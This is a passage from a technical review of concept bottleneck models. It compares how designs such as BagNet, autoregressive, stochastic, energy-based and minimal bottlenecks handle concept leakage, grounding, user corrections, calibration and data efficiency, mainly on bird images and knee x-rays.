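|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 |
| Concept embedding | Instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 |
| Joint bottleneck | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 |
| Joint bottleneck | Instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 |

A joint bottleneck model has no path around its scores, so its 3.6-point gap must come from the probing method, perhaps because f was trained together with the rest of the network and the probe was not. The method may also explain part of the 7.2-point gap, but the 15.3-point gap is far too large to explain this way. A probe on the embedding model's vectors reached 75.0% accuracy with class-level labels and 68.6% with instance-level labels, close to the model's own results. The information missing from the scores is therefore in the vectors, and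 a user who reads only the scores can't see it.

Concept scores can also carry information about the species that doesn't come from the named body part. One likely cause is the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence one position in a network's features. In a ResNet-50 it covers most or all of the image. BagNet, a similar network, limits it to a small square patch. Saralajew and colleagues trained both kinds of network on class-level concept labels alone, gave each concept its own features, and took its score from the best-matching position. A probe then predicted the species from the scores.

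| Network | Patch width | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Most of the species information in the ResNet's scores depended on a view wider than 33 pixels. The 43% is close to the 37.5% that a classifier reached using the crowdworkers' labels, but the match is partly coincidence, since the BagNet's accuracy was only 25% when it learned from those same instance-level labels. The networks also differ in ways other than patch size, and Saralajew and colleagues don't claim to separate the causes exactly.

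Raman and colleagues had found that depth mattered more than the receptive field, but the two results are compatible. When they kept the receptive field constant, deeper networks were still easier to fool, which shows that depth has its own effect. They also used drawings with unrelated concepts, so a wider view offered no useful clues, whereas it offers many in the bird images.

Joint training can also make the scores match their named concepts less well. When the BagNet-33 was trained on the label loss as well, species accuracy from the scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%, even though the model used small patches and separate features for each concept.

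Concept scores can also depend on the size of the network's activations. A score is usually a product w · h, which equals ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the concept's weights w and the activations h. The angle measures how well the image matches the concept, but a longer h makes every positive score larger. In a standard bottleneck model, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths at 1, species accuracy dropped from 39.8% to 3.4%. The model was weak to begin with, but much of the information it used to predict species clearly came from the size of the activations.

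### The head stands in for the tail

Each score comes from one known small patch, so it can be traced to its source without a saliency method. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the right body part in images 224 pixels wide. A random point would pass about 7% of the time. The table gives the share of concepts that passed for BagNet-33 with each kind of label.

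| Body part | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model mostly used the head to predict concepts of the body, wings and tail, probably because those labels depend on the species and the head is the best clue to it. Instance-level labels reduced this reliance on the head, but the results for tails and legs were still no better than chance. Limiting the patch size stops a score from combining evidence from distant parts of the image, but the labels determine which patch the model uses.

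The researchers also blurred the relevant body part and measured how far the concept score dropped. The BagNet-33 model's scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than when a random area was blurred. The concept embedding model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034, 0.017 more than for a random area. The blur still changed the embedding model's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, and a user who looked only at the concept scores would see almost no reason for the change.

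Some of this difference comes from the scale, since probabilities near 1 barely move even when the logit changes a lot. But users read the probability. BagNet-33's larger drops also came mainly from blurring the head, with an average drop of 0.755 there and 0.135 when the blur covered other parts.

### Birds with one feature changed

These tests all remove or locate evidence, whereas SUB, the set of generated bird images with one altered feature, replaces it with evidence for a different feature. Bader and colleagues measured how often a model reported the new feature and how often it still reported the original one.

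| Model | Concept labels | Reported the new feature | Still reported the old feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | Class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | Class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Independent bottleneck | Instance-level | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | Instance-level | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| Concept embedding | Class-level | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| People | – | 94.0% | 3.2% |

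With class-level labels, the plain models reported the missing feature more often than the visible one, even though they were about 97% accurate on the concepts of ordinary photographs. Bader and colleagues note that no model found the new feature more than half the time, and compare this with random guessing. That comparison is of limited use, because a model that calls every feature absent would score zero on new features and perfectly on old ones. It is more useful to read the two columns together, and by that measure instance-level labels helped the independent model a little and the concept embedding model did best.

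The embedding model's lead seems to conflict with its tiny response to blurred body parts, but the embedding model in this experiment may have learned quite different things from the one that Saralajew and colleagues trained on class-level labels. The model in this experiment was only 81% accurate on ordinary photographs, while theirs was 95% accurate.

The six vision-language models, CLIP and its relatives, had an easier task because they only had to pick the right option for a body part, such as one of several crown colours. The best model identified the new feature in 46.8% of the pictures, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. This matters for any bottleneck that takes its concept scores from such a model, though large chat models may well do better.

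### What better grounding costs

Several designs encourage a concept predictor to use the right region. Most networks average their features over the whole image before predicting concepts, which mixes features from the tail with features from the head. Huang and colleagues removed the averaging and added 2,000 part prototypes, which are learned vectors meant to represent parts of a bird. The model finds the position that best matches each prototype and computes concepts from those matches. With extra losses that keep features aligned with their positions in the image, the model passed the body-part test 42.4% to 70.5% of the time. It was also 1.4 to 3.1 points more accurate at predicting species than the plain bottleneck.

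The new model needs extra components, including a loss that requires knowing which concepts belong to the same body part. Part of the improvement may come from the test, because Huang and colleagues read the new model's maps from its prototypes but used a saliency method for the other models. A feature at the tail's position in a deep network can still contain information from the head, so a match in the right place does not prove grounding. Their masking test gives stronger evidence, because blacking out the relevant parts reduced the full model's concept accuracy much more than that of a version without the alignment losses.

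Jeon and colleagues trained a model without concept labels. It has one prototype per concept and uses CLIP to identify which image patches match the concept's name. On the bird images, the highlighted area contained the right body part for 72% of concepts, compared with 65% for the label-free model and 54% for VLG-CBM. Species accuracy was 75.2%, about a point below VLG-CBM's. But the model's concept scores kept 79% of their value when the body part was missing. VLG-CBM's 54% is surprising because its labels come from an object detector, but evidently locating a concept in the training images doesn't make the trained model use that part of the image.

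Another approach cuts the image into segments and compares each one with stored examples of a concept. Saralajew and colleagues point out that one recent method of this kind does not segment the images in CUB, the standard benchmark, but treats each photograph as a single part, so it loses the benefit of segmentation there.

Small patches guarantee that each score is local, but going from the ResNet-50 to the BagNet-33 lowered concept accuracy by 5 points and the species accuracy achievable from the scores by 29. Instance-level labels cost money to collect, and on the birds they also lowered species accuracy, by 14 points for the joint bottleneck and 9 for the embedding model. Some of that lost accuracy had probably come from recognising the species rather than the concepts. Another option is to collect images with more varied combinations of concepts, which in Raman and colleagues' experiments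 made the scores more consistent between images with the same true concept value.

### Is outside evidence always wrong?

Some concepts, such as a bird's size and overall shape, depend on the whole bird and can't be judged from a 33-pixel patch. When a branch hides the tail, the rest of the bird is also a reasonable guide to the tail's colour. Saralajew and colleagues accept Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that some leakage is necessary when the concepts are incomplete, as they are on CUB. But they object to crediting the extra accuracy to the named concepts before anyone knows where it comes from.

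Raman and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that a predictor which uses outside evidence may be accurate, but its scores stop explaining anything and become easier to disrupt. Their objection seems right when a user reads the score as a report on the image. If a model infers a bone spur from the general look of an arthritic knee, a radiologist gains nothing from using it to double-check for the spur. The objection matters less for someone who wants only the best guess about a feature that the image doesn't show.

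The claimed harm to corrections has not been tested directly, because Saralajew and colleagues didn't measure it. The gains from corrections on the bird dataset don't settle the question, because its concepts are labeled by class, so correcting them reveals the species.

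## What is gained by giving concepts probability distributions?

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the concept predictor g gives each concept one number and predicts it separately from the others. Several designs replace these numbers with a probability distribution over the concepts. The distribution can show how unsure the model is about a concept, for example when a branch hides a bird's belly. It can also let one correction update related concepts, so that when a user enters "yellow breast", "yellow belly" becomes more likely. Finally, it can limit the information a score carries beyond the meaning of its concept, because random noise hides small differences between scores.

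### Predicting concepts one after another

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tackled leakage by passing only hard concepts to the label predictor f. Their model samples zeros and ones from g's probabilities, runs f on each sample and averages the results:

p(y | x) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | c⁽ᵐ⁾), where each c⁽ᵐ⁾ is a sample from p(c | x)

They used M = 200 samples. If "red wing" has a probability of 0.7, f receives a 1 in about 140 samples and a 0 in the rest. The average of f's outputs still depends on the 0.7, but f was trained only on true concepts, so it could not learn to use information encoded in the exact probability.

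Sampling works badly when g ignores how concepts depend on each other. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and a blurry photograph leaves the two equally likely. If g treats them as independent, a quarter of the samples have both and another quarter have neither. The label predictor f never saw such an animal in training. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts in a fixed order, each one with the help of those before it:

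p(c | x) = ∏ₖ p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

This is an autoregressive model. It first samples "fur", then samples "scales" knowing the answer.

A correction to an early concept affects the later ones automatically. To make a correction affect earlier concepts too, the model weights each sample by the probability of the corrected value given that sample's earlier concepts. Suppose fur has a probability of 0.7, and scales have a probability of 0.05 if there is fur and 0.9 if there isn't. When a user confirms scales, the samples with fur get a total weight of 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 and those without fur get 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The probability of fur drops from 0.7 to 0.035 / 0.305, or about 0.11.

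Havasi and colleagues tested the model on the birds and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task is to predict a warning score from 0 to 15, which rises as a patient's vital signs become more abnormal. The researchers defined its 22 concepts themselves, such as "severe hypotension" (very low blood pressure), which adds 3 points to the score, and "mild fever", which adds 1. In the table, a model's concept predictions count as correct only if all of them are correct.

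| Model | Hospital, all concepts | Hospital, score | Birds, all concepts | Birds, species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model predicted concepts best on both tasks, but part of its lead on the birds is probably due to longer training. The soft independent model and the plain hard model train g on the same loss and have identical concept results on the hospital data. They differ by 20 points on the birds, probably because the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60. The rise from the hard model's 68.0% to the autoregressive model's 81.4% is a fairer estimate of what the dependencies between concepts add, although the autoregressive model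 trained for 200 passes.

The class-level bird labels also suit this design unusually well, because the first few concepts nearly determine the rest. A model that picks a species early and then outputs that species' concept labels would get all the concepts right exactly when it gets the species right, and the two accuracies are almost equal (81.4% and 81.7%). The gain on the hospital data, where concepts vary from patient to patient, was 2.3 points.

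Hard concepts make an incomplete concept set more costly, because the missing information can't leak through. Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units for this case, and a measure of how much the model needs it:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The completeness of a concept set is measured as the information the concepts hold about the label, divided by the information the concepts and the input together hold about it. A value of 1 means the concept set is complete. With the side channel, the hard model matched the accuracy of a soft joint model at every concept set size tested, and corrections still worked.

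### Concepts as clouds of points

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, wanted to show users when a concept is ambiguous. Their model, ProbCBM, represents concept j by a normal distribution over vectors instead of a single vector:

zⱼ ~ N(μⱼ(x), diag(vⱼ(x)))

The network predicts the centre μⱼ and the variances vⱼ from the image. The model also learns two fixed vectors per concept, called anchors, one for "present" (aⱼ⁺) and one for "absent" (aⱼ⁻). The probability of the concept depends on which anchor a sampled vector is closer to:

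p(cⱼ = 1 | zⱼ) = σ(s(‖zⱼ − aⱼ⁻‖ − ‖zⱼ − aⱼ⁺‖))

where s is a learned scale. With s = 1, a sample that lies 1 unit from "present" and 3 units from "absent" gives σ(2), or 0.88. The model averages this over many samples. It predicts the species by comparing the concept vectors with an anchor for each class, so it can trace doubt about the species back to doubt about particular concepts.

ProbCBM calculates a concept's uncertainty as the product of its variances, which measures how large the cloud of possible vectors is. An ordinary model also gives a cruder measure, p(1 − p), which is largest when the probability p is 0.5. Penaloza and colleagues compared the two on sample bird images and found that ProbCBM often gave low uncertainty for concepts that were visibly unclear. They were promoting a rival training method and looked at only a few examples, but other evidence supports their finding.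 When Raman and colleagues hid the body part that a concept describes, ProbCBM's predicted value changed by less than one point on average. They didn't measure its uncertainty separately, but if the model had detected that a bird's tail was hidden, for example, its prediction of the tail's colour should have become less certain.

ProbCBM has separate variances for each concept, so its distribution contains no correlations between concepts. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2024) therefore expect corrections to help ProbCBM no more than they help an ordinary concept embedding model.

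### One correction, several updates

Vandenhirtz and colleagues put the correlations into the model. Their stochastic model treats the logits of all the concepts, η, as one draw from a multivariate normal distribution:

η ~ N(μ(x), V(x))

Here μ lists the mean logit of each concept, and the covariance matrix V records how much each logit varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The model draws a set of logits, converts each to a probability with the sigmoid, samples zeros and ones, and passes those to a linear f. The training loss has three parts:

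−log Σₘ exp(−Σᵢ L_C(cᵢ, σ(ηᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾))) + λ₁ L_Y(y, (1/M) Σₘ f(c⁽ᵐ⁾)) + λ₂ Σ_{i≠j} |(V⁻¹)ᵢⱼ|

The first part is the concept loss. For each of M = 100 draws, the exponential gives the probability of getting every concept right, and the loss is low when the average of these probabilities is high. The second part is the label loss for the average prediction. A smooth approximation of the sampling step lets the label loss train g. The third part penalises off-diagonal entries of the precision matrix V⁻¹. Such an entry is zero when two logits are unrelated once all the others are known, so the penalty removes links that the data don't clearly support.

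When a user corrects the concepts in a set A, the remaining concepts B get a new mean and covariance from the standard formulas for a normal distribution:

new μ_B = μ_B + V_BA V_AA⁻¹ (η′_A − μ_A)

new V_BB = V_BB − V_BA V_AA⁻¹ V_AB

where η′_A holds the corrected logits. Suppose the model gives "yellow breast" and "yellow belly" mean logits of −0.5, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Both concepts then have a probability of σ(−0.5) = 0.38. The user sees a yellow breast, and the model sets that logit to 2, a shift of 2.5. The mean logit for the belly becomes

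−0.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 1.5

so its probability rises from 0.38 to 0.82. Its variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the correlation had been −0.8, as it might be for yellow and black bellies, the same correction would have lowered the second probability to 0.08. In a plain bottleneck model, it would have stayed at 0.38 either way.

The update also spreads mistakes, so if the user was wrong about the breast, the model is now wrong about the belly too. Vandenhirtz and colleagues leave the problem of uncertainty in the user's answers for later work.

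### Choosing the corrected value

The size of the update depends on the number that stands for "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training logits, which can shift related concepts in the wrong direction here. If that percentile is 2 and the model had already predicted a logit of 3, entering "present" would lower the logit by 1 and make the related concepts less likely.

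Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore choose the corrected logits that make the user's answers as probable as possible, subject to two limits. Each logit has to move in the direction of the answer, and together they have to stay inside a confidence region around the prediction:

(η′_A − μ_A)ᵀ V_AA⁻¹ (η′_A − μ_A) ≤ χ²

where χ² is the 99% cutoff of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per corrected concept. For a single concept, the cutoff is 6.63, so the logit moves by √6.63 = 2.58 standard deviations. In the example, the breast's logit would go to −0.5 + 2.58 = 2.08, close to the 2 used above. On the birds, this rule made corrections more effective than the percentile rule did.

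Oddly, under this rule a single correction always moves a related concept's logit by 2.58 × r × s, however wrong or right the original prediction was. Here r is the correlation between the two concepts and s is the related concept's standard deviation. If the model had already given the yellow breast a probability of 0.95 (a logit of 3), a user who confirmed it would still move the belly's probability from 0.38 to about 0.83. With Havasi and colleagues' weighting of samples, confirming a concept that already has a probability of 0.95 can change the probability of any other concept by at most 0.05.

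The usual experiments hide this effect because they start by correcting the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also tried correcting concepts in random order, and their model still beat the alternatives. On the bird dataset, most of these random corrections confirm predictions that were already right. But confirming a concept there is also informative, since it narrows down the species and therefore its other concepts.

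### How well the updates work

Before any corrections, the stochastic model was about as accurate as the others. It got 69.9% of bird species right, compared with 67.7% for a plain hard model, 69.6% for a concept embedding model and 69.2% for the autoregressive one. As concepts were corrected, its concept and species accuracy rose faster than those of the other models, especially over the first few corrections. The autoregressive model caught up only when nearly all the concepts had been corrected. This held for the birds, for artificial data with built-in correlations, and for CIFAR-10 with 143 concepts labelled by CLIP. The embedding model could have done better if the researchers had trained it with the simulated corrections that its designers recommend.

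Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the covariance to a bottleneck model that is already trained. They freeze that model, use its logits as the means, and train only a small module that predicts V. They tested this method on the birds with one covariance matrix for all images. The area under the curve is the species accuracy averaged over the whole course of corrections, on a scale from 0 to 1.

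| Model | Species accuracy | Area under the correction curve | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 67.4% | 0.955 | 7,204 s |
| Stochastic, trained from scratch | 65.5% | 0.967 | 8,134 s |
| Post-hoc stochastic | 68.4% | 0.968 | 740 s |
| Post-hoc, trained on simulated corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 14,084 s |

The 740 seconds cover only the added module. Training the plain model first brings the total to 7,944 seconds, hardly less than for the stochastic model. The module does save time for a developer who already has a model or can't retrain it. Switching it off also restores the original predictions exactly, which would matter for a medical model that a regulator has approved.

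The gain from corrections is small on this measure, about 1.3 points. Even the plain model averages 0.955, because corrected class-level concepts soon identify the species. The stochastic model trained from scratch did better than the post-hoc one over the first few corrections, which a real user is most likely to make. But it started nearly two points below the plain model, whereas a similar version in Vandenhirtz and colleagues' experiments started half a point above it. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that using only one dataset is the main limitation of their study. A dataset with instance-level labels, such as the knee x-rays, would be a more useful second test than another with class-level labels.

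### Scoring whole combinations

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, don't compute the label from the concepts at all. Their model scores every combination of input, concepts and label by its energy, a number that is low when the parts fit together. The total is the sum of three neural networks' outputs:

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c E_concept(x, c) + λ_g E_global(c, y)

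The networks measure how well the label fits the input, how well each concept fits the input, and how well the concepts fit the label. Lower energy means higher probability. For the label alone,

p(y | x) = exp(−E_class(x, y)) / Σₘ exp(−E_class(x, yₘ))

where the sum runs over all the classes. Training raises the probability of the true labels and concepts under each network. To predict, the model starts from a guess and adjusts the concepts and the label together by gradient descent until the total energy stops falling.

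Suppose there are two species and one concept, with both weights equal to 1:

| Combination | Input and species | Input and concept | Concept and species | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly, species A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| No yellow belly, species A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Yellow belly, species B | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.9 |
| No yellow belly, species B | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.7 |

The model predicts a yellow belly and species A. Based on the input alone, the belly is slightly more likely not to be yellow (0.3 against 0.5), but the evidence for species A outweighs that. If the user enters "no yellow belly", only the second and fourth rows remain and the prediction changes to species B.

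The species can therefore determine the concepts, which greatly helps on datasets with class-level labels. On the bird images, the energy-based model got all 112 concepts right for 71.3% of images, compared with 39.6% for a concept embedding model and 36.4% for a plain bottleneck. Their species accuracies were 81.2%, 79.6% and 75.9%, respectively. On the CelebA faces, which have instance-level labels, the energy-based model got all the concepts right for 47.8% of images, barely more than the 47.3% that Xu and colleagues quote for ProbCBM.

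The same formula also gives probabilities that an ordinary bottleneck model can't provide directly, such as the probability that a Kentucky warbler with a black bill also has a black crown. For one warbler species, the estimates were within 0.01 of the true values on average.

But E_class is a side channel. At prediction time, Xu and colleagues weight the three energies 1 : 1 : 0.01, so the energy linking concepts to the label has very little effect unless its values are much larger than the others. With that weighting, the model in the example would pick species A whatever the user entered for the belly. The real energies may differ in scale, but the results are consistent with a weak link. Corrections improved the uncorrected concepts more than in any competing model, yet species accuracy after corrections was lower than for a plain bottleneck. Xu and colleagues attribute this gap to the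 strict bottleneck of the other models. The gap is a serious drawback for anyone who wants corrections to change the decision.

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2024) combine energy functions with a fixed set of concept vectors in *EQ-CBM*, aiming to make concepts more consistent between images.

### Limiting what a score can carry

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the concept loss trains a unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

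Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model adds noise with a variance of 1 to each unit and pulls the unit towards a target tⱼ, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. For two normal distributions with a variance of 1, it reduces to a squared distance:

γ Σⱼ ½ (ĉⱼ − tⱼ)²

where ĉⱼ is the unit's value before the noise and γ sets the strength. To correct a concept, a user's answer simply sets the unit to 3 or −3, so there is no need for percentiles.

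The noise makes it possible to calculate how much extra information a unit can carry. If a unit's deviations from its target have a standard deviation of 0.1, they can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.007 bits. All 112 bird units together could carry less than one extra bit, while identifying one of 200 species takes 7.6 bits. Without noise, even tiny deviations could carry any amount of information.

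To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images out of the concept list. They measured the share of the uncertainty about those properties that the units removed beyond what the true concepts reveal. The table lists this share as "extra information."

| Model | Shapes3d, extra information | Shapes3d, label accuracy | Birds, extra information | Birds, species accuracy |
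|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 45.5% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Plain bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Energy-based | 47.1% | 100% | 4.5% | 77.1% |
| Autoregressive | 18.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Stochastic | 21.8% | 29.7% | 3.6% | 73.5% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On Shapes3d, the concepts carry little information about the label, so a model without leakage should score about 30%. The autoregressive and stochastic models score about that, even though their units carry plenty of extra information, because they turn the units into zeros and ones before passing them to f. Sampling hard concepts therefore keeps leakage out of the label prediction about as well as the strong penalty does. The penalty also makes the concept scores cleaner, which matters if people read them.

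The weak penalty seems to remove almost all the extra information, but the model still predicts the Shapes3d label perfectly. So the units must contain information about the label that the researchers' measure doesn't capture, because it covers only the selected properties. The penalty also removed much less on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the strong penalty reduced the share of extra information only from 18.5% in the plain model to 17.6%.

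Almudévar and colleagues found that minimal models with weak and medium penalties improved most when users corrected only some of the concepts. On the animal images, where little information leaked, all the models responded about equally to corrections.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* takes a similar approach but penalises the total information that the concepts hold about the input, I(X; C), while rewarding information about the label. The researchers added this penalty to six existing designs without changing their structure. On the birds, it raised the species accuracy of ProbCBM from 71.8% to 74.1% and of the autoregressive model from 76.1% to 77.7%. It also reduced leakage, measured by how much each concept's score reveals about other concepts beyond their true correlation, from 4.69 to 2.01 for a soft joint model and from 4.30 to 2.43 for ProbCBM. Without the penalty, ProbCBM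 leaked almost as much as the soft joint model, so giving concepts a distribution does not by itself prevent leakage.

Hard concepts don't guarantee clean scores either. A hard model trained jointly scored 4.31, also close to the soft model's score, while a hard model trained independently scored 3.77.

It is less clear whether compression explains these gains. On some measurements, plain models held less information about the input than the penalised ones did. The researchers respond that the plain models "over-compress" by discarding useful features along with the noise. They also tried six penalty strengths, but the results were inconclusive, so they settled on 0.5. The method seems to help on the bird images, but on the animal images it made little difference to accuracy, and several models got slightly worse.

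### Calibration and cost

An uncertainty estimate is useful if it is calibrated, which means that concepts with a predicted probability of 80% are present about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Vandenhirtz and colleagues measured it for the concepts, with these results:

| Model | Birds | CIFAR-10 | Artificial data |
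|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, hard | 2.44% | 4.93% | 22.38% |
| Concept embedding | 3.25% | 7.11% | 23.55% |
| Autoregressive | 2.73% | 6.07% | 13.54% |
| Stochastic, one matrix for all images | 2.33% | 2.88% | 20.10% |
| Stochastic, a matrix for each image | 1.85% | 2.22% | 15.57% |

The stochastic model with a matrix for each image was the best calibrated on both image datasets, and the autoregressive model was the best calibrated on the artificial data. On the birds, the improvement over the plain model is only 0.6 points, since most attributes are absent and easy to predict with confidence. The improvement is larger on CIFAR-10, but the concept labels there come from CLIP, so good calibration means that the model's confidence matches how often it agrees with CLIP.

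Better uncertainty estimates help users decide which concepts to check. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first raised the stochastic model's accuracy much faster than correcting concepts at random. Plain models also benefited from this strategy, so a developer can use it without a covariance matrix.

The autoregressive model is the slowest to run because it samples its concepts one at a time. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that its predictions on the bird data took 15 times as long as those of the other models. In Havasi and colleagues' experiments, one pass through the bird data took 83 seconds for the autoregressive model and 51 for the plain hard model. On the hospital data, where the rest of the network is small, the times were 173 and 27 seconds.

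The stochastic model is as fast as a plain one at 112 concepts, but its covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts. The matrix has 6,328 distinct entries for 112 concepts and would have about 10 million for the 4,500 concepts of a label-free ImageNet model. The more accurate version predicts a new matrix for every image. The largest experiment, on CIFAR-100 with 892 concepts, used 10 samples instead of 100 to save memory.

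### Doubt about the model itself

The distributions in ProbCBM and the stochastic model describe how ambiguous an image is for one trained network, not the uncertainty about whether that network has learned the concept properly. A network can be confidently wrong about a kind of image it has never seen, and its predicted variances can be wrong for such images too.

Bayesian methods address this by considering many possible networks instead of one. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with little computation by running the network several times with random units switched off and measuring uncertainty by the spread of the answers. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* uses it to produce soft concept scores without leaked information. The Gaussian process that Debole and colleagues fitted to a few hundred labelled images in 2026 is also Bayesian.

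*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures how reliable each concept label written by a language model is, and uses the result in training. Earlier methods treat these labels as certain. The measurements come with guarantees that don't depend on assumptions about the data's distribution. These guarantees apply to the concept labels, whereas the guarantee for Zhang and colleagues' prototype classifier covers the final label. *ReCBM* (2026) uses uncertainty to control how concepts influence one another, which could make a doubtful concept less likely to cause errors in others.

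## Does concept supervision save data and protect against shifts?

Concept labels give a model more information about each training example than the task label alone, so a model trained with them might need fewer examples. They might also make the model more reliable under a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data it receives in use. Both benefits appear in some experiments but not in others.

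### Fewer x-rays, more labels

Koh and colleagues retrained their models on random subsets of the data. On the knee x-rays, a sequential bottleneck model trained on about 25% of the data predicted the grade about as well as the standard model. On the birds, the standard and joint models were the most accurate at every training set size, and the joint model was only slightly ahead when data were scarce.

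The knee model needed fewer x-rays but more labels. A quarter of the training set is about 5,300 x-rays, which need about 58,700 labels because each has ten concepts and a grade. Labeling the full set with grades alone takes only 21,340 labels. Koh and colleagues argue that using more labels to save x-rays can still be worthwhile in medicine, because a new example may require an expensive or invasive procedure, while a doctor already looking at an image can add readings cheaply.

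Concept supervision probably helped so little on the bird data because the concept labels were assigned by class, so they add nothing about a particular photograph beyond its species. The knee readings add information about each image.

### When the bottleneck should need less data

Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple case mathematically. The input x has d normally distributed dimensions, each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance σ_C², and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise of variance σ_Y². They compared an independent bottleneck, which fits one linear regression from inputs to concepts and another from concepts to label, with a single regression from inputs to label. The measure is excess error, the squared error beyond that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples n grows,

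excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

The standard model estimates d weights from labels that contain both kinds of noise. In the bottleneck, label noise affects only the k weights of the label predictor, so the bound multiplies it by k/d. Concept noise still affects regressions with d weights, so the bottleneck doesn't reduce its effect.

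With k = 10, d = 1,000 and label noise of 1, the ratio of the bottleneck's excess error to the standard model's is 0.11/1.1 = 0.10 if the concept noise is 0.1, and 1.01/2, or about 0.5, if the concept noise is 1. Koh and colleagues also give exact formulas for finite datasets. With 2,000 examples, concept noise of 0.1 and inputs of variance 1, the excess error is about 1.10 for the standard model and 0.105 for the bottleneck. The standard model would need about 11,500 examples to match the bottleneck.

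These figures assume that the concepts are complete and every relationship is linear. The ratio can't exceed 1 under those assumptions, so the analysis leaves out the cases in which a bottleneck does worse. The limit also describes large datasets, but people mostly want to save data when they have little of it.

The formula doesn't explain the knee result well either. Margeloiu and colleagues' label predictor had an error of 0.16 when given the true concepts, while Koh and colleagues' standard model had an error of 0.441 when given the x-ray. Comparing the squared errors suggests that only about 13% of the remaining uncertainty comes from the step between concepts and grade. The ratio would then be about 0.87, which means saving 13% of the data instead of 75%. This is a rough estimate, because 0.441 includes errors that more data would remove. A more likely explanation is that a deep network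 also has to learn which features of an x-ray matter, and ten readings per image give it more information about that than one grade does.

### How many concepts to use

An incomplete set of concepts can still help when data are scarce. In *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024) study bottlenecks built on CLIP, where each concept is a direction in the space of image vectors. They assume that the label is an exact linear function of the vector, and define ε as the squared length of the part of that function that no combination of the concepts can express. Their theorem implies that a smaller concept set is better with few examples, while ε matters more as the number of examples grows.

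The theorem's exact formula appears to be wrong. The proof replaces the pseudoinverse of a product of two matrices with the product of their pseudoinverses, which is not valid in general. If ε = 0 and there are at least as many examples as concepts, least squares finds the rule exactly, but the formula still gives a positive error.

The main conclusion survives a direct calculation. Suppose that the inputs are normally distributed, the true rule has a squared length of 1, and n is larger than k + 1 but smaller than d. The expected squared errors are

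bottleneck: ε(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

classifier on the full vector: 1 − n/d

When d = 512, k = 50 and ε = 0.1, the errors with 100 examples are 0.20 for the bottleneck and 0.80 for the direct classifier. With 500 examples, they are 0.11 and 0.02. The bottleneck learns quickly because it has few weights to fit, but its error can't fall below ε.

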